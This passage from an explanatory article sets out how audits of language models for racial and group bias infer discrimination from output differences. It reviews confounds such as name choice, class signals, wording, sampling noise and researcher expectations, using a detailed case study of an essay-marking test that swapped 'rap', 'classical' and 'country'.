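# Measurement confounds in audits of AI outputs for racial and group bias

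## How an audit infers bias from a difference in outputs

A bias audit of a language model is an experiment that tests whether the model treats racial or other social groups differently. The auditor writes prompts, the texts the model responds to, that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as the name at the top of a résumé, and compares the replies. Social scientists call this a correspondence audit, a name that dates from when researchers sent applications to human employers by post or fax.

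Courts and regulators have started to care whether a difference in outputs reflects bias. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many large companies, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. An audit can show fairly easily that two groups get different results, but it is harder to show why, because the prompts may have differed in more than the group and the auditor's choice of test may have affected the result.

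### What the model is asked

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a typical hiring audit. They tell the model that it is a hiring manager, give it one real job posting and one invented candidate, and ask whether to call the candidate for a phone screen. The model must answer only yes or no. A separate query repeats the posting and the candidate's schooling, work history, age and gender, but changes the name. One name in each pair comes from a list of distinctively Black names and the other from a list of distinctively white names.

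The researchers gave each of fourteen models 24,024 such pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave the same answer for both names in most pairs. It answered yes to the white name and no to the Black name in 953 pairs, and did the reverse in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, divided by 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. The flip rate, the share of pairs in which the answer changed in either direction, was much larger at 5.8 percent.

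Some audits study tasks other than hiring, and a name is only one possible cue, the auditors' term for a feature that signals a group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tests a model on ordinary requests for advice. In one request, a user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor. The cue can be a stored note that the user's name is Tyrone, a note that the user is a Black male, the same question written in African American English, or an earlier conversation by a Black user. The right answer does not depend on race in any version, so the paper counts a difference in answers between groups as bias.

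### Where the method came from

Employers see more of an applicant than economists can see in ordinary employment data, so a difference in hiring between Black and white workers with similar records could come from something missing in the records. To address this, some researchers sent pairs of trained actors, one from a minority and one white, to apply for the same job. Critics pointed out that two people are never alike in everything an employer might notice. The actors also knew what the study was for, and someone who expects discrimination may interview differently.

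Fictitious applicants avoid both difficulties. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They took names from Massachusetts birth certificates, choosing those far more common in one racial group than in the other, and asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They excluded Maurice and Jerome, which were common among Black men but not widely recognised as Black names. For most advertisements, they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés and randomly assigned a Black name to one résumé in each pair.

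Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names, a difference of 3.20 percentage points. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience did. A stronger résumé raised the rate by 2.29 points for applicants with white names but by only 0.51 points for those with Black names, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

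Nearly two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, sending 83,643 applications to 108 large companies. They aimed at 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. The estimated gap was 2.1 points, and the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

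These two experiments are the human benchmarks for audits of models. Gao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points as larger than the human gap, which they give as 1.6 points, but Kline and colleagues themselves report a human gap of 2.1 points, about the same as the model's. None of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' audit significantly favoured white names, and several favoured Black ones. Other audits of models have found either no difference that survived statistical correction or a slight preference for women and non-white candidates, as *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) did with applicants for teaching jobs.

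### The gap as a formula

Take one case file and imagine both versions of it. Write Y(b) for the outcome the file would get with a Black cue and Y(w) for the outcome it would get with a white cue. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The group gap is the average difference between them, which Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, write as

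group gap = E[Y(b) − Y(w)]

where E stands for the average over all the files. A negative number means that files do worse with the Black cue. The 2004 gap is then −3.20 points and the 2022 gap −2.1. Gao and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their signs need reversing.

No employer can judge the same application for the first time twice, so a field experiment observes only one of the two outcomes for each résumé. What it can compute is the average outcome of the files that carried a Black cue minus the average outcome of the files that carried a white cue. That difference has two parts:

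observed difference = (group gap among the Black-cued files) + (difference that would remain if every file had carried the white cue)

The second part does not depend on how the decision-maker reacts to race. Randomly assigning names makes the files equally strong in both groups on average, so the second part averages zero.

Without random assignment, the auditor has to assume there is no unmeasured confounding. Gaebler and colleagues use the example of prosecutors who read police reports and decide whether to bring charges. An analyst with the same reports can compare similar cases and estimate the effect of the arrested person's race. This requires ignorability, the assumption that, among cases that look alike to the analyst, race is unrelated to how prosecutors would decide each case if the suspect's race were held fixed. If prosecutors also read witness statements that the analyst never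 sees, and white suspects' files contain such statements more often, the analyst will attribute the statements' effect to race.

With a language model, an auditor can easily observe both outcomes by submitting the same file under both cues in separate conversations. The inference also requires that nothing relevant changes except the group signal, and submitting the file twice does not guarantee this.

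*Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) states this assumption precisely. Let y(z, v) be the decision, where z is the race in the file and v is everything else that bears on the decision, such as a criminal record or a neighbourhood. If the file states the race outright and v stays the same, the comparison is y(1, v) − y(0, v), an all-else-equal effect. If the file gives only a name, such as DeShawn or Connor, the reader may infer a neighbourhood or a record from it as well as a race. The comparison is then y(1, v(1)) − y(0, v(0)), where v(1) and v(0) are what each name leads the reader to believe about those other factors.

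Scholars disagree about whether that invalidates the experiment. Some hold that measuring an effect of race requires keeping everything else equal, so the extra inferences contaminate the result. Others hold that such associations are part of what a racial category is, so that what remains without them no longer counts as race. Leavitt argues that comparisons with the associated traits held equal and comparisons where they vary both measure legitimate causal effects, and that researchers must say which one they want. The choice can change the result. In an experiment on Hispanic voters that Leavitt reanalysed, voters preferred Hispanic candidates when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity as they do in society, but showed no detectable preference when those traits were held equal. An auditor who wants to know whether a model reacts to race as such needs the all-else-equal comparison,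 which changing only the name may not provide.

### Unequal treatment and unequal results

A model can treat identical applications the same way and still select one group less often. For example, a screening program might ignore names but favor unbroken employment. If one group has more career breaks, a smaller share of its members will pass. An audit that changes only the name on a résumé will correctly find no gap, even though pass rates among real applicants differ by group.

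American employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but disproportionately disadvantages one group, even if the employer did not intend this (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2000). Kline and colleagues cite a 2019 lawsuit of each type. In the first, staff at a retail chain allegedly told a man that the chain did not consider men for sales jobs. In the second, a trucking firm's physical test allegedly screened out women.

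New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an audit of the tools' results. Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the auditor computes the share of applicants the tool selects in each race and sex category and divides it by the share in the most selected category. If a tool selects 40 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants, the Black impact ratio is 0.75. A public comment on the proposed rules objected that this equates bias with any difference in scores between groups. The ratio does not show whether the tool responded to race, to something correlated with race, or to real differences in qualifications. It does show how the tool's decisions affect actual applicants, which swapping names on invented résumés cannot. *Beyond the Name* (2026), an experiment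 with constructed résumés, makes the same distinction. It presents its results as measurements of how models respond under controlled conditions, not as estimates of discrimination in hiring at large.

The legal standing of the results-based test is shifting. According to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026), the US Justice Department argued in June 2026 that the EEOC's rules are unconstitutional where they allow liability for unequal effects alone. The statute still provides for that liability. The statistical distinction between unequal treatment and unequal results does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, and correspondence audits test for unequal treatment.

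### Reading the numbers

A gap measured on a finite number of files is an estimate. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range around that estimate, built by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Gao and colleagues computed theirs by redrawing their job postings at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gap each time, for 2,000 rounds. For GPT-3.5-turbo, with the sign as in the formula above, the interval runs from −2.43 to −1.82 points. It excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The interval does not account for confounds, which are things that differ along with the group signal and could themselves produce the gap. A larger sample narrows the interval but does not remove confounding.

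The size of a gap also has to be judged against how much scores vary. A three-point gap in essay marks is large if nearly all essays score within a few points of each other, and small if marks range widely. A standardized effect size divides the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from the average. A three-point gap is an effect size of 0.3 if the standard deviation is 10, and 0.1 if it is 30.

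Running more tests also raises the expected number of false alarms. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a researcher who makes 100 comparisons where no difference exists should expect about five. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With fourteen models, it falls from 0.05 to about 0.0036, and the results for two models that seemed to favour Black names, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are no longer statistically significant. Another approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among a study's reported findings. Kline and colleagues held this rate to 5 percent and classified 23 of the 108 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, so they expected at most about one of the 23 to be a mistake.

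*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports 1,386 comparisons in the larger of its two studies, and no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. That result alone would not show that the differences were small. For pain ratings, the researchers could also bound every difference within one point on a ten-point scale. Their smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points for strong painkillers.

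Finally, the model's own answers vary. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program always picks the most likely piece; at higher settings, it sometimes picks others. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the noise but can hide or exaggerate a difference in a yes-or-no task. If a Black name lowers the probability of yes from 80 to 77 percent, the answer is still yes and the audit misses the difference, while a drop from 51 to 48 percent changes every yes to a no.

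Models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Young and Matthews cite a test of a clinical system at its default settings, in which the decision differed in 8.7 percent of identical reruns. Such random changes go in both directions and tend to cancel in the average gap, but they all add to the flip rate. A flip rate therefore means little until the auditor has rerun the unchanged prompts.

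### One gap, several causes

In a hypothetical audit, a model marks several hundred school essays out of 100. The auditor submits each essay twice, once under a Black-sounding name and once under a white-sounding one. The average mark is 78 under the Black-sounding names and 81 under the white-sounding ones, a gap of −3 with a confidence interval that excludes zero. At least five different explanations could account for this result.

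The model may be discriminating. It takes the writer to be Black and gives the same work three points less.

A name can also carry information other than race. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a name can mix ancestry or class with broader cultural cues. If a model deducts ten points whenever a name suggests that the writer is poor, regardless of race, and 40 percent of the Black names and 10 percent of the white names on the list suggest it, this deduction alone produces a three-point gap between the groups' average scores. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for a class effect in their own data, using the education of mothers who gave their babies each name. Within a racial group, names from less educated families did not get fewer callbacks. This counts against class as the explanation for employers' behavior, but it does not rule out a class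 effect for a model or another list of names.

Wording and format can also produce a difference in outputs. If the auditor signals race by adding a sentence to only one version of the essay, the two prompts differ in length and content as well as in race. Any added sentence about the writer might change the scores slightly. If the model scores only in steps of ten, a change that lowers 30 percent of the essays by one step reduces the average score by three points. The test format can affect outputs as much as the group does, according to *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026).

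A difference between groups can also come from the particular names an audit samples. Suppose an audit uses four names per group, and one of the white names belongs to a celebrated novelist. If that name adds twelve points to every essay under it, the white average rises by three. Real names do vary this much. In the 2004 experiment, employers called back 15.9 percent of the applicants named Brad and 5.9 percent of those named Todd, both white names. Among the names used for Black women, the rate was 9.6 percent for Ebony and 2.2 percent for Aisha. Much of that variation may be luck, since each male name went out on only about 70 résumés. Yet model audits often use very few names. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes 5,400 queries in each run on a model, with three names for each combination of gender and origin, and lists the small number of names as a limitation. Running more queries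 with the same three names would not remove that limitation.

The last possible explanation for a gap is the researchers' own expectations. Suppose they try ten versions of the marking instructions, and the gaps scatter between −3 and +3 and average zero. If they expect bias against Black writers, they could take the version that shows −3 for the one that works and publish it, without any intent to cheat. Bertrand and Mullainathan raised the same concern about older studies that used actors, whose training in one case began with an introduction to employment discrimination. Using prompts instead of actors removes the actors' expectations, but not those of the people who write and select the prompts.

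Several of these causes may operate at once, sometimes in opposite directions. If the model deducts three points for race but adds three because the Black names on the list also suggest ambitious, well-educated families, the audit finds no difference. A coarse format can hide a real preference, and so can a task in which nearly everyone fails. In the 2004 study, 83 percent of the advertisements led to no callbacks for any applicant, so its tables count those employers as treating the races equally, even if they would have treated better candidates unequally. Averages can also hide opposite biases. Kline and colleagues found almost no overall difference between men and women because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Researchers who expect a fair model can also stop at the first version of the instructions that shows no gap.

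## One word in a school essay: a gap with several explanations

In May 2024 three education researchers had five language models mark a school essay, then mark it again with one word changed. From the new marks, they concluded that the models were racist. The audit was small and informal, and the models are long out of date. But the researchers published the essay, the prompt and the averages, and a week later they published a second test that weakened their conclusion. Readers can use both tests to check which explanations fit the first result.

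### Rap or classical

In *GenAI is Racist. Period* (2024), Mishra, Warr and Oster asked models to mark two versions of a paragraph about preparing to study, written in the voice of a seventh-grader with spelling mistakes. The student tidies the desk, finds a snack, reviews notes, makes flashcards and walks around to get energised, "usually with some rap music playing". The second version changes only "rap" to "classical". The researchers told each model that a seventh-grade student had written the passage and asked for "highly personalized feedback" and a score from 0 to 100. Each model marked each version 50 times.

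They compared the scores and the reading level of the feedback. They measured reading level with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the US school grade a text suits.

| Model | Score, classical | Score, rap | Rap minus classical | Reading level, classical | Reading level, rap | Rap minus classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.72 | 82.52 | −2.20 | 8.91 | 8.61 | −0.30 |
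| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.96 | 77.22 | −1.74 | 8.89 | 8.75 | −0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 84.70 | 83.50 | −1.20 | 8.04 | 7.93 | −0.11 |
| Claude Opus | 80.96 | 80.84 | −0.12 | 9.23 | 8.32 | −0.91 |
| Gemini | 81.43 | 81.02 | −0.41 | 10.48 | 10.91 | +0.43 |

Two of the ten differences were statistically significant: GPT-4 Turbo's scores (p < 0.05) and the reading level of Claude Opus's feedback (p < 0.001).

Mishra and colleagues compared the models to a human teacher. Some people guess a student's race and background from musical taste. If a teacher gave the classical listener a higher mark and the rap listener simpler comments, they wrote, we would rightly call that teacher racist. The models had done the same, so the researchers concluded that "these generative AI tools are racist". In a note, they anticipated the complaint that they had picked the worst-looking models. They answered that schools were adopting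 the tools uncritically and that they saw their own job as pointing to possible concerns.

### Country music

One reader on LinkedIn asked whether the finding was racism or bias in general. Others doubted that a taste for classical music was a good proxy for race. Many people claim online that classical music is good for the brain, helps with sleep and relieves stress, and a model trained on those claims might favor a student who studies to it, whatever the student's race.

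In *Racist or just biased?*, Warr, Mishra and Oster responded by rerunning the test with "country" in place of "classical". Americans tend to picture country fans as white, so a model that marks students down for seeming Black should still score the country essay higher than the rap one.

| Model | Score, country | Score, rap | Rap minus country | Reading level, country | Reading level, rap | Rap minus country |
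|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.80 | 83.10 | +0.30 | 8.91 | 8.87 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.29 | 77.74 | −0.55 | 8.67 | 8.96 | +0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 83.90 | 85.06 | +1.16 | 7.97 | 7.83 | −0.14 |
| Claude Opus | 80.79 | 80.47 | −0.32 | 8.50 | 8.28 | −0.22 |
| Gemini | 79.76 | 81.42 | +1.66 | 10.02 | 9.96 | −0.06 |

The authors reported that "the effect disappeared". Three of the five models gave the rap essay the higher average. They said their other studies had led them to expect racism, and acknowledged that their first conclusion "may also reflect confirmation bias on our part".

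They kept it, for several reasons. Psychologists have found that people picture classical fans as white and upper-class and rap fans as Black or working-class, and the text that models learn from probably contains the same stereotypes. They also pointed out that country music is an imperfect comparison because it signals class as well as race. Country also has lyrics, like rap and unlike most classical music, which might be why country and rap scored alike.

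Their most ambitious argument was that classical music's reputation reflects a ranking of cultures that has racial roots. They thought this ranking explained why researchers have looked for cognitive benefits in Western classical music and not in jazz, South Indian Carnatic music or the verbal complexity of rap. On this view, a model that learned the ranking from its training data would pass on systemic racism even if it never inferred the student's race.

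The point about class is fair, but it also weakens the original claim. If a penalty for seeming working-class explains why country and rap scored alike, the same penalty could explain why classical beat rap, with no role for race. The averages fit that explanation, or a bonus for classical music, better than a penalty specific to rap. Classical scored above country in all five models, by about 1.0 point on average, nearly the same as its 1.1-point lead over rap. This comparison is rough because the classical essay was not run again alongside the country one.

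The argument about systemic racism may well be right, but it supports a different claim from the first post, which was about models treating a student differently because of the race that a word implies. A model that rewards any mention of classical music could do so without inferring race. It would still disadvantage groups whose students mention classical music less often, which is a matter of unequal results. Measuring that would require knowing what students in each group write. The classical–rap gap could still count as racial on the broader view of race that Leavitt describes, though not as an all-else-equal effect.

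Many teachers probably heard only about the first test. Three weeks after the follow-up, Klein (2024) wrote in *AI and Equity, Explained*, an *Education Week* guide for schools, that a tool like ChatGPT "will give higher marks to the classical lover than the rap fan". Klein did not mention country music, and neither did New Mexico State University, Warr's employer, when it described the research that autumn in its *AI in education*.

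### How far the scores move on their own

The second test also shows how much the results vary when the music stays the same, which the authors did not comment on. The rap essay and the prompt were identical in both weeks, so music cannot explain any change in the essay's marks. GPT-4o's average mark for it rose from 83.50 to 85.06. That 1.56-point rise is larger than the 1.20-point gap between classical and rap first reported for the model. The reading level of Gemini's feedback on the rap essay fell by 0.95, from 10.91 to 9.96. The authors had relied on a smaller gap, 0.91, when they wrote that Claude assumed classical fans were a whole grade more advanced.

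In the first table, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the largest score gap, 2.20 points, yet it was not statistically significant. Assuming the authors used an ordinary t-test, the model's individual scores must have had a standard deviation above five points. With 50 runs per version, that much variation leaves a margin of error of more than two points on the difference. This also weakens the country test, where the authors no longer detected an effect, because they could easily have missed a real rap penalty of one point.

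The authors also made ten comparisons, for which a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.005. Claude's reading-level result is well below that, but GPT-4 Turbo's score gap, marked with a single star, probably isn't. The direction of the score gaps does support the authors, since all five had the same sign, which would happen only one time in sixteen if each sign were random. They wrote that the reading-level pattern held for every model, but Gemini's feedback was more complex for the rap essay.

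Claude's reading-level gap is the most reliable result in the two tests. Its feedback on the rap essay scored 8.32 the first time and 8.28 the second, so the model was fairly stable on this measure. Its feedback on the classical essay scored 9.23, well above both rap scores and the 8.50 for country. Something about the word "classical" probably changed the feedback.

### The team's other experiments

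Warr and colleagues expected racism partly because of an earlier experiment with GPT-3.5, in which Warr, Oster and Roger Isaac had submitted identical student writing with varying descriptions of the student. In the follow-up post, Warr and colleagues recalled their surprise that the model gave higher scores to a student described as Black but lower scores to one who "attended an inner-city school". They suspected that OpenAI had trained the model not to react badly when a prompt mentions race outright, though they said they could not prove it.

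The journal version, *Implicit Bias in Large Language Models* (Warr, Oster and Isaac, 2024), gives a more careful account. Naming a race raised scores above those from a control prompt, but the scores for "Black" and "White" did not differ significantly. The higher score for a Black student is therefore relative to the control and does not establish a gap between Black and white students. Scores did differ when the descriptions only implied race. In *BAIS*, a post publicising the preprint, Mishra (2023) described this as bias that "came roaring back" once correlates of race replaced the explicit label. But the gap Mishra reported was between students from low-income families or public schools and affluent students at elite private schools. Those descriptions indicate wealth and schooling, whatever they imply about race. Either a model trained to hide a racial bias or one that responds only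 to class could produce this pattern.

Warr, Oster and Isaac also found that the model was more likely to show bias when the descriptions changed within a single chat, so at least some of what they measured depended on how they set up the test.

The team's results with newer models were less clear-cut. Warr told NMSU that GPT-4o was more biased than its predecessors, but that with explicit racial labels the bias was "just not in the expected direction". With white students, for example, the model used less confident and more analytical language. *GenAI and Equity*, Warr's July 2025 slides for New Mexico legislators, presents the rap and classical comparison under the heading "Chatbots are Biased", a more modest claim than the original one.

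The slides also include a maths test that *Dollar General or Whole Foods?* (2026) reports in more detail. Eight models each graded two versions of a worksheet 30 times. One version mentions Whole Foods, a Tesla and violin recitals, while the other mentions Dollar General, a pickup truck and quinceañeras, the fifteenth-birthday celebrations of many Latin American families. Both have the same arithmetic and four of six correct answers, so both should get 67 percent. The average grades were 97.23 for the first version and 95.82 for the second, a significant gap of 1.41 points.

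Nearly all of that gap comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which marked the second version 10.17 points lower. Averaged over the eight models, that accounts for 1.27 of the 1.41 points. GPT-4 Turbo also marked the second version significantly lower, by 2.13 points. GPT-4o mini marked it one point higher, which is within the range of chance. The other five models gave both versions perfect marks every time despite the errors, so the task could not reveal a bias in them. Gemini's gap is far too large and regular to be noise, but the two worksheets differ in ethnicity as well as class, and in details such as quinoa and rice, so the experiment cannot show which difference the model reacted to.

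### Which explanations the essay test leaves open

Racial discrimination remains possible. The study did not test whether the models took the rap listener to be Black, for instance by asking them separately to describe the writer. Furze's *Racist, Robotic, and Random*, an educator's commentary on the dispute, concludes that nobody can settle whether GPT infers race from music, because such models are opaque. That seems too pessimistic. The country test made one version of the racial explanation less likely without looking inside any model, and testing more genres could provide further evidence. Jazz, for example, has Black origins and considerable prestige, so it would help separate race from status.

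A serious rival explanation is that the marker responded to something else the word conveys, and the choice of essay makes this more likely. The paper describes the music as irrelevant to the passage, but the passage is about how a student prepares to study, and the music is part of that routine. A marker who believes that classical music aids concentration could judge the classical version a slightly better answer to the question. In the version on Warr's slides, the essay stays the same and the instructions mention that the student likes rap or classical music. That removes this particular problem, though classical music is still associated with intelligence and class.

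Wording could also affect the results in a more mechanical way. The audit included no neutral word swap, so there is no baseline for how much a one-word edit moves the marks. The reading-level measure also depends on the words chosen. The Flesch–Kincaid formula adds 11.8 times the average number of syllables per word, and "classical" has three syllables where "rap" has one. Personalised feedback is likely to mention the student's music. In a 200-word reply, using "classical" once in place of "rap" raises the grade level by about 0.12, which is roughly the whole gap for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Claude's gap would take about eight mentions, so the formula alone is unlikely to explain it.

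Another gap in the evidence is that the first test's 500 replies all concern one essay and one pair of words. More runs would show more precisely how these models mark this paragraph, but not how they would mark a better essay or one on another subject. The Hechinger Report describes a later study, published by Tan, Phalen and Demszky in 2026, that drew on 600 essays.

The researchers themselves raised the possibility that their expectations influenced their findings, and the misreading of Gemini's reading level fits that explanation. They also tried a second genre only after critics had questioned the first. But they made their data available, ran the country test within a week and published a result that counted against them.

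## What names, dialects and labels convey besides race

Like the musical taste in the school essay, the names, dialects and explicit labels that most audits use can convey more than a person's race.

### Information equivalence

Political scientists have encountered this problem in survey experiments. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) asked Americans whether they would support using force against a country that was developing nuclear weapons. To isolate the effect of democracy, they told some respondents that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. But respondents who read "democracy" were also more likely to picture a rich, mostly white and Christian country allied with the United States, and any of those beliefs could make someone less willing to attack it. In the basic version of the survey, all ten background beliefs measured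 differed between the two groups.

Their name for the missing condition is information equivalence. Let Z be the wording a respondent sees, either 0 or 1, and let B(Z) be what that respondent then believes about everything other than the factor under study. The condition is

B(1) = B(0) for every respondent

If a name, dialect or label changes beliefs only about the factor being studied, such as race, any difference in answers must come from those beliefs. If it also changes other beliefs, the measured effect may be very different from the effect of interest and may even have the opposite sign. Randomly assigning the wording does not help, because the wording itself produces the extra beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues expect people to infer whatever goes with the stated fact in the real world. Language models learn from text about the same world, so they could easily pick up the same correlations.

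The obvious remedies only partly worked. Asking respondents to think of the country in the abstract had no effect. Stating more background details mostly equalised beliefs about those details. Another experiment compared welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya, and included a rating of each applicant's quality as a worker. The rating narrowed the difference in beliefs about work experience and criminal records, but respondents still had different beliefs about childhood poverty and the chance of having another baby. The best remedy was a story in which chance decided the key fact, such as whether an assassin's bullet killed a president and ended a democracy. This remedy isn't available for a job applicant's race, because no plausible story makes race a matter of chance.

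### What people read into a name

Class is the best-documented signal besides race. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys in which 11,530 respondents judged people's likely education, income or class from their names. Respondents ranked white and Asian names highest, Black names lower and Hispanic names lowest. When one survey also stated each person's degree, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names and the same degree. The difference was considerably smaller for Ivy League degrees but did not disappear.

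Applicants with identical schooling on their résumés therefore may not look equally well-off. The result also weakens Bertrand and Mullainathan's check of their own names, which used mothers' actual education rather than what employers assume. But the surveys explicitly asked people to think about class, which a hiring manager may never do.

Names that signal race clearly tend to signal low status too. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people which race they associated with names from New York birth records. About 92 percent of boys named DaQuan have Black mothers, as do about the same share of boys named Jabari. But only 12.8 percent of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 56.8 percent of the Jabaris'. Respondents identified Black names as Black 91.8 percent of the time when the names came from the quarter with the least educated mothers,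 but only 59.5 percent of the time when they came from the quarter with the most educated mothers.

Names chosen for a strong racial signal tend to carry a strong class signal too, while names from better-educated families can hide discrimination because people recognise them as Black less often. Suppose a decision-maker takes five points off whenever an applicant seems Black, and never mistakes a white name for a Black one. An audit will measure a gap of −4.6 points with names that people recognise as Black 91.8 percent of the time, but only −3.0 points with names they recognise 59.5 percent of the time, even though the decision-maker is equally biased in both.

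Surnames also affect perceived race. Respondents recognised Black first names 82.5 percent of the time when paired with a surname such as Washington, and 66.5 percent of the time with one such as Becker. Gaddis suggests that name choice might help explain why three similar audits of for-profit degrees disagreed about racial discrimination. The audit that found no discrimination had given its Black applicants generic or typically white first names with Black surnames.

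Names convey more than race. In *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, Elder and Hayes (2023) had people rate 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, and the ratings varied widely even among names associated with the same race and gender. Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most strongly signal age. People were much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as white than as Black.

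The name lists that Tonneau and colleagues used in their audit of advice can also convey age, religion and national origin. They took the 50 names most specific to each combination of race and gender from each of three databases. In one database, the Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mamie, while the white women's names include Alyse, Cami and Krysta, which sound decades younger. In another, the white men's names include Avrohom and Yitzchok, which are common among Orthodox Jews, and the Black men's names include Mamadou and Ibrahima, which are common in West Africa. Choosing the names most specific to a race favours names from small communities and immigrant families, because few other people use them.

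### Rare names and split names

Language models can also treat names differently because of how the names are split into tokens and how often they appear in the training text. A program called a tokenizer first breaks the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and splitting rarer ones into fragments. BERT, an early language model, receives "Nancy" as a single token, but GPT-2 receives it as "N" and "ancy". The model also has fewer examples to learn from when a name is rare in the training text.

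An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tested whether splitting names into several tokens could explain why BERT treats names differently. They first checked 5,748 names from US voter files and confirmed that the tokenizer keeps white names and men's names whole more often than others. They then put 686 names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the right answer does not depend on the name. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing a particular word. With Nichelle in the question, the model chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457. They repeated this for hundreds of words to build a profile of each name.

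A simple classifier that sorts profiles into two groups was nearly always right for almost every pair of groups. It would have been right about half the time if names made no difference. It could tell Black women's names from white women's names when all were single tokens, and single-token names from longer ones when all belonged to Black women. Race and token length therefore each had an effect with the other held fixed, though the effects were weaker in two other early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

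A profile shows that a model treats two sets of names differently, but not which set it treats worse. The matching also did not control for how common the names were, so rarity could explain some of the token-length effect.

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five small open models which of two first names better fitted a sentence, such as one about going to a 20th high-school reunion. A name's gender mattered most, followed by its age, popularity and race. The number of tokens a name was split into made no visible difference. Putting the more popular name second multiplied the odds of the model choosing the second name by up to 3.2, compared with up to 1.47 for putting the whiter name second. The paper reports a general preference for white names, but in two of the five models the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction.

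The experiment involved no decisions about people, and an older-sounding name is a sensible answer for a 20th reunion. All the names came from lists of the 500 most popular in the 1980s or 2010s, so the results have little bearing on the rare names that fill many audit lists.

Even if the rarity of some names, or the way a tokenizer splits them, explained a gap, the gap would still harm people with those names. An and Rudinger make this point about tokenization and add that knowing the cause might suggest a technical fix.

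### Why "white" is an unusual label

Stating a person's race outright avoids guesswork about names but creates a different imbalance. American writers often mention that someone is Black but seldom mention that someone is white. Linguists call the category that is usually left unstated "unmarked". For example, "Black president" is a familiar phrase, but writers usually refer to a white president as just "president".

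Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, inserted labels for six racial groups into template sentences. They had models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. For each group they computed

gap = error rate for the group − average error rate over all six groups

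where the error is calling a positive or neutral sentence negative. On one set of templates, most of the models they had trained for the task made this error significantly more often for sentences about white people. The researchers report similar patterns with other templates and with models they simply prompted. Taken at face value, the models are prejudiced against white people. The researchers think it more likely that an explicit "white" is rare in the training text and throws the models off, but they offer this as a hypothesis.

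Some of the templates suggest another explanation. One positive example praises "a splendid show" of a group's heritage. With "Hispanic" in the blank, this is an ordinary compliment, but with "white", many readers would associate it with white nationalism. A model that labels the second version negative may be interpreting it correctly. This can't explain every case, because other templates only define occupations, and a definition of a white cartoonist is odd but has no political meaning.

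In both cases, swapping "Black" for "white" changes more than race. Dropping the label from the white version does not solve the problem, because only one prompt then mentions race. In Warr, Oster and Isaac's experiment, mentioning race at all was enough to raise scores.

### One group, four cues

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether auditors would reach the same conclusion regardless of which cue they used. They expanded 501 requests for advice into 4,440 about health, 5,000 about salaries and 5,000 about legal problems. They then combined these with names, explicit labels, African American English and earlier conversations to produce 14.8 million prompts. They ran the prompts on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B. The salary requests called for a dollar figure and the others for a yes or no.

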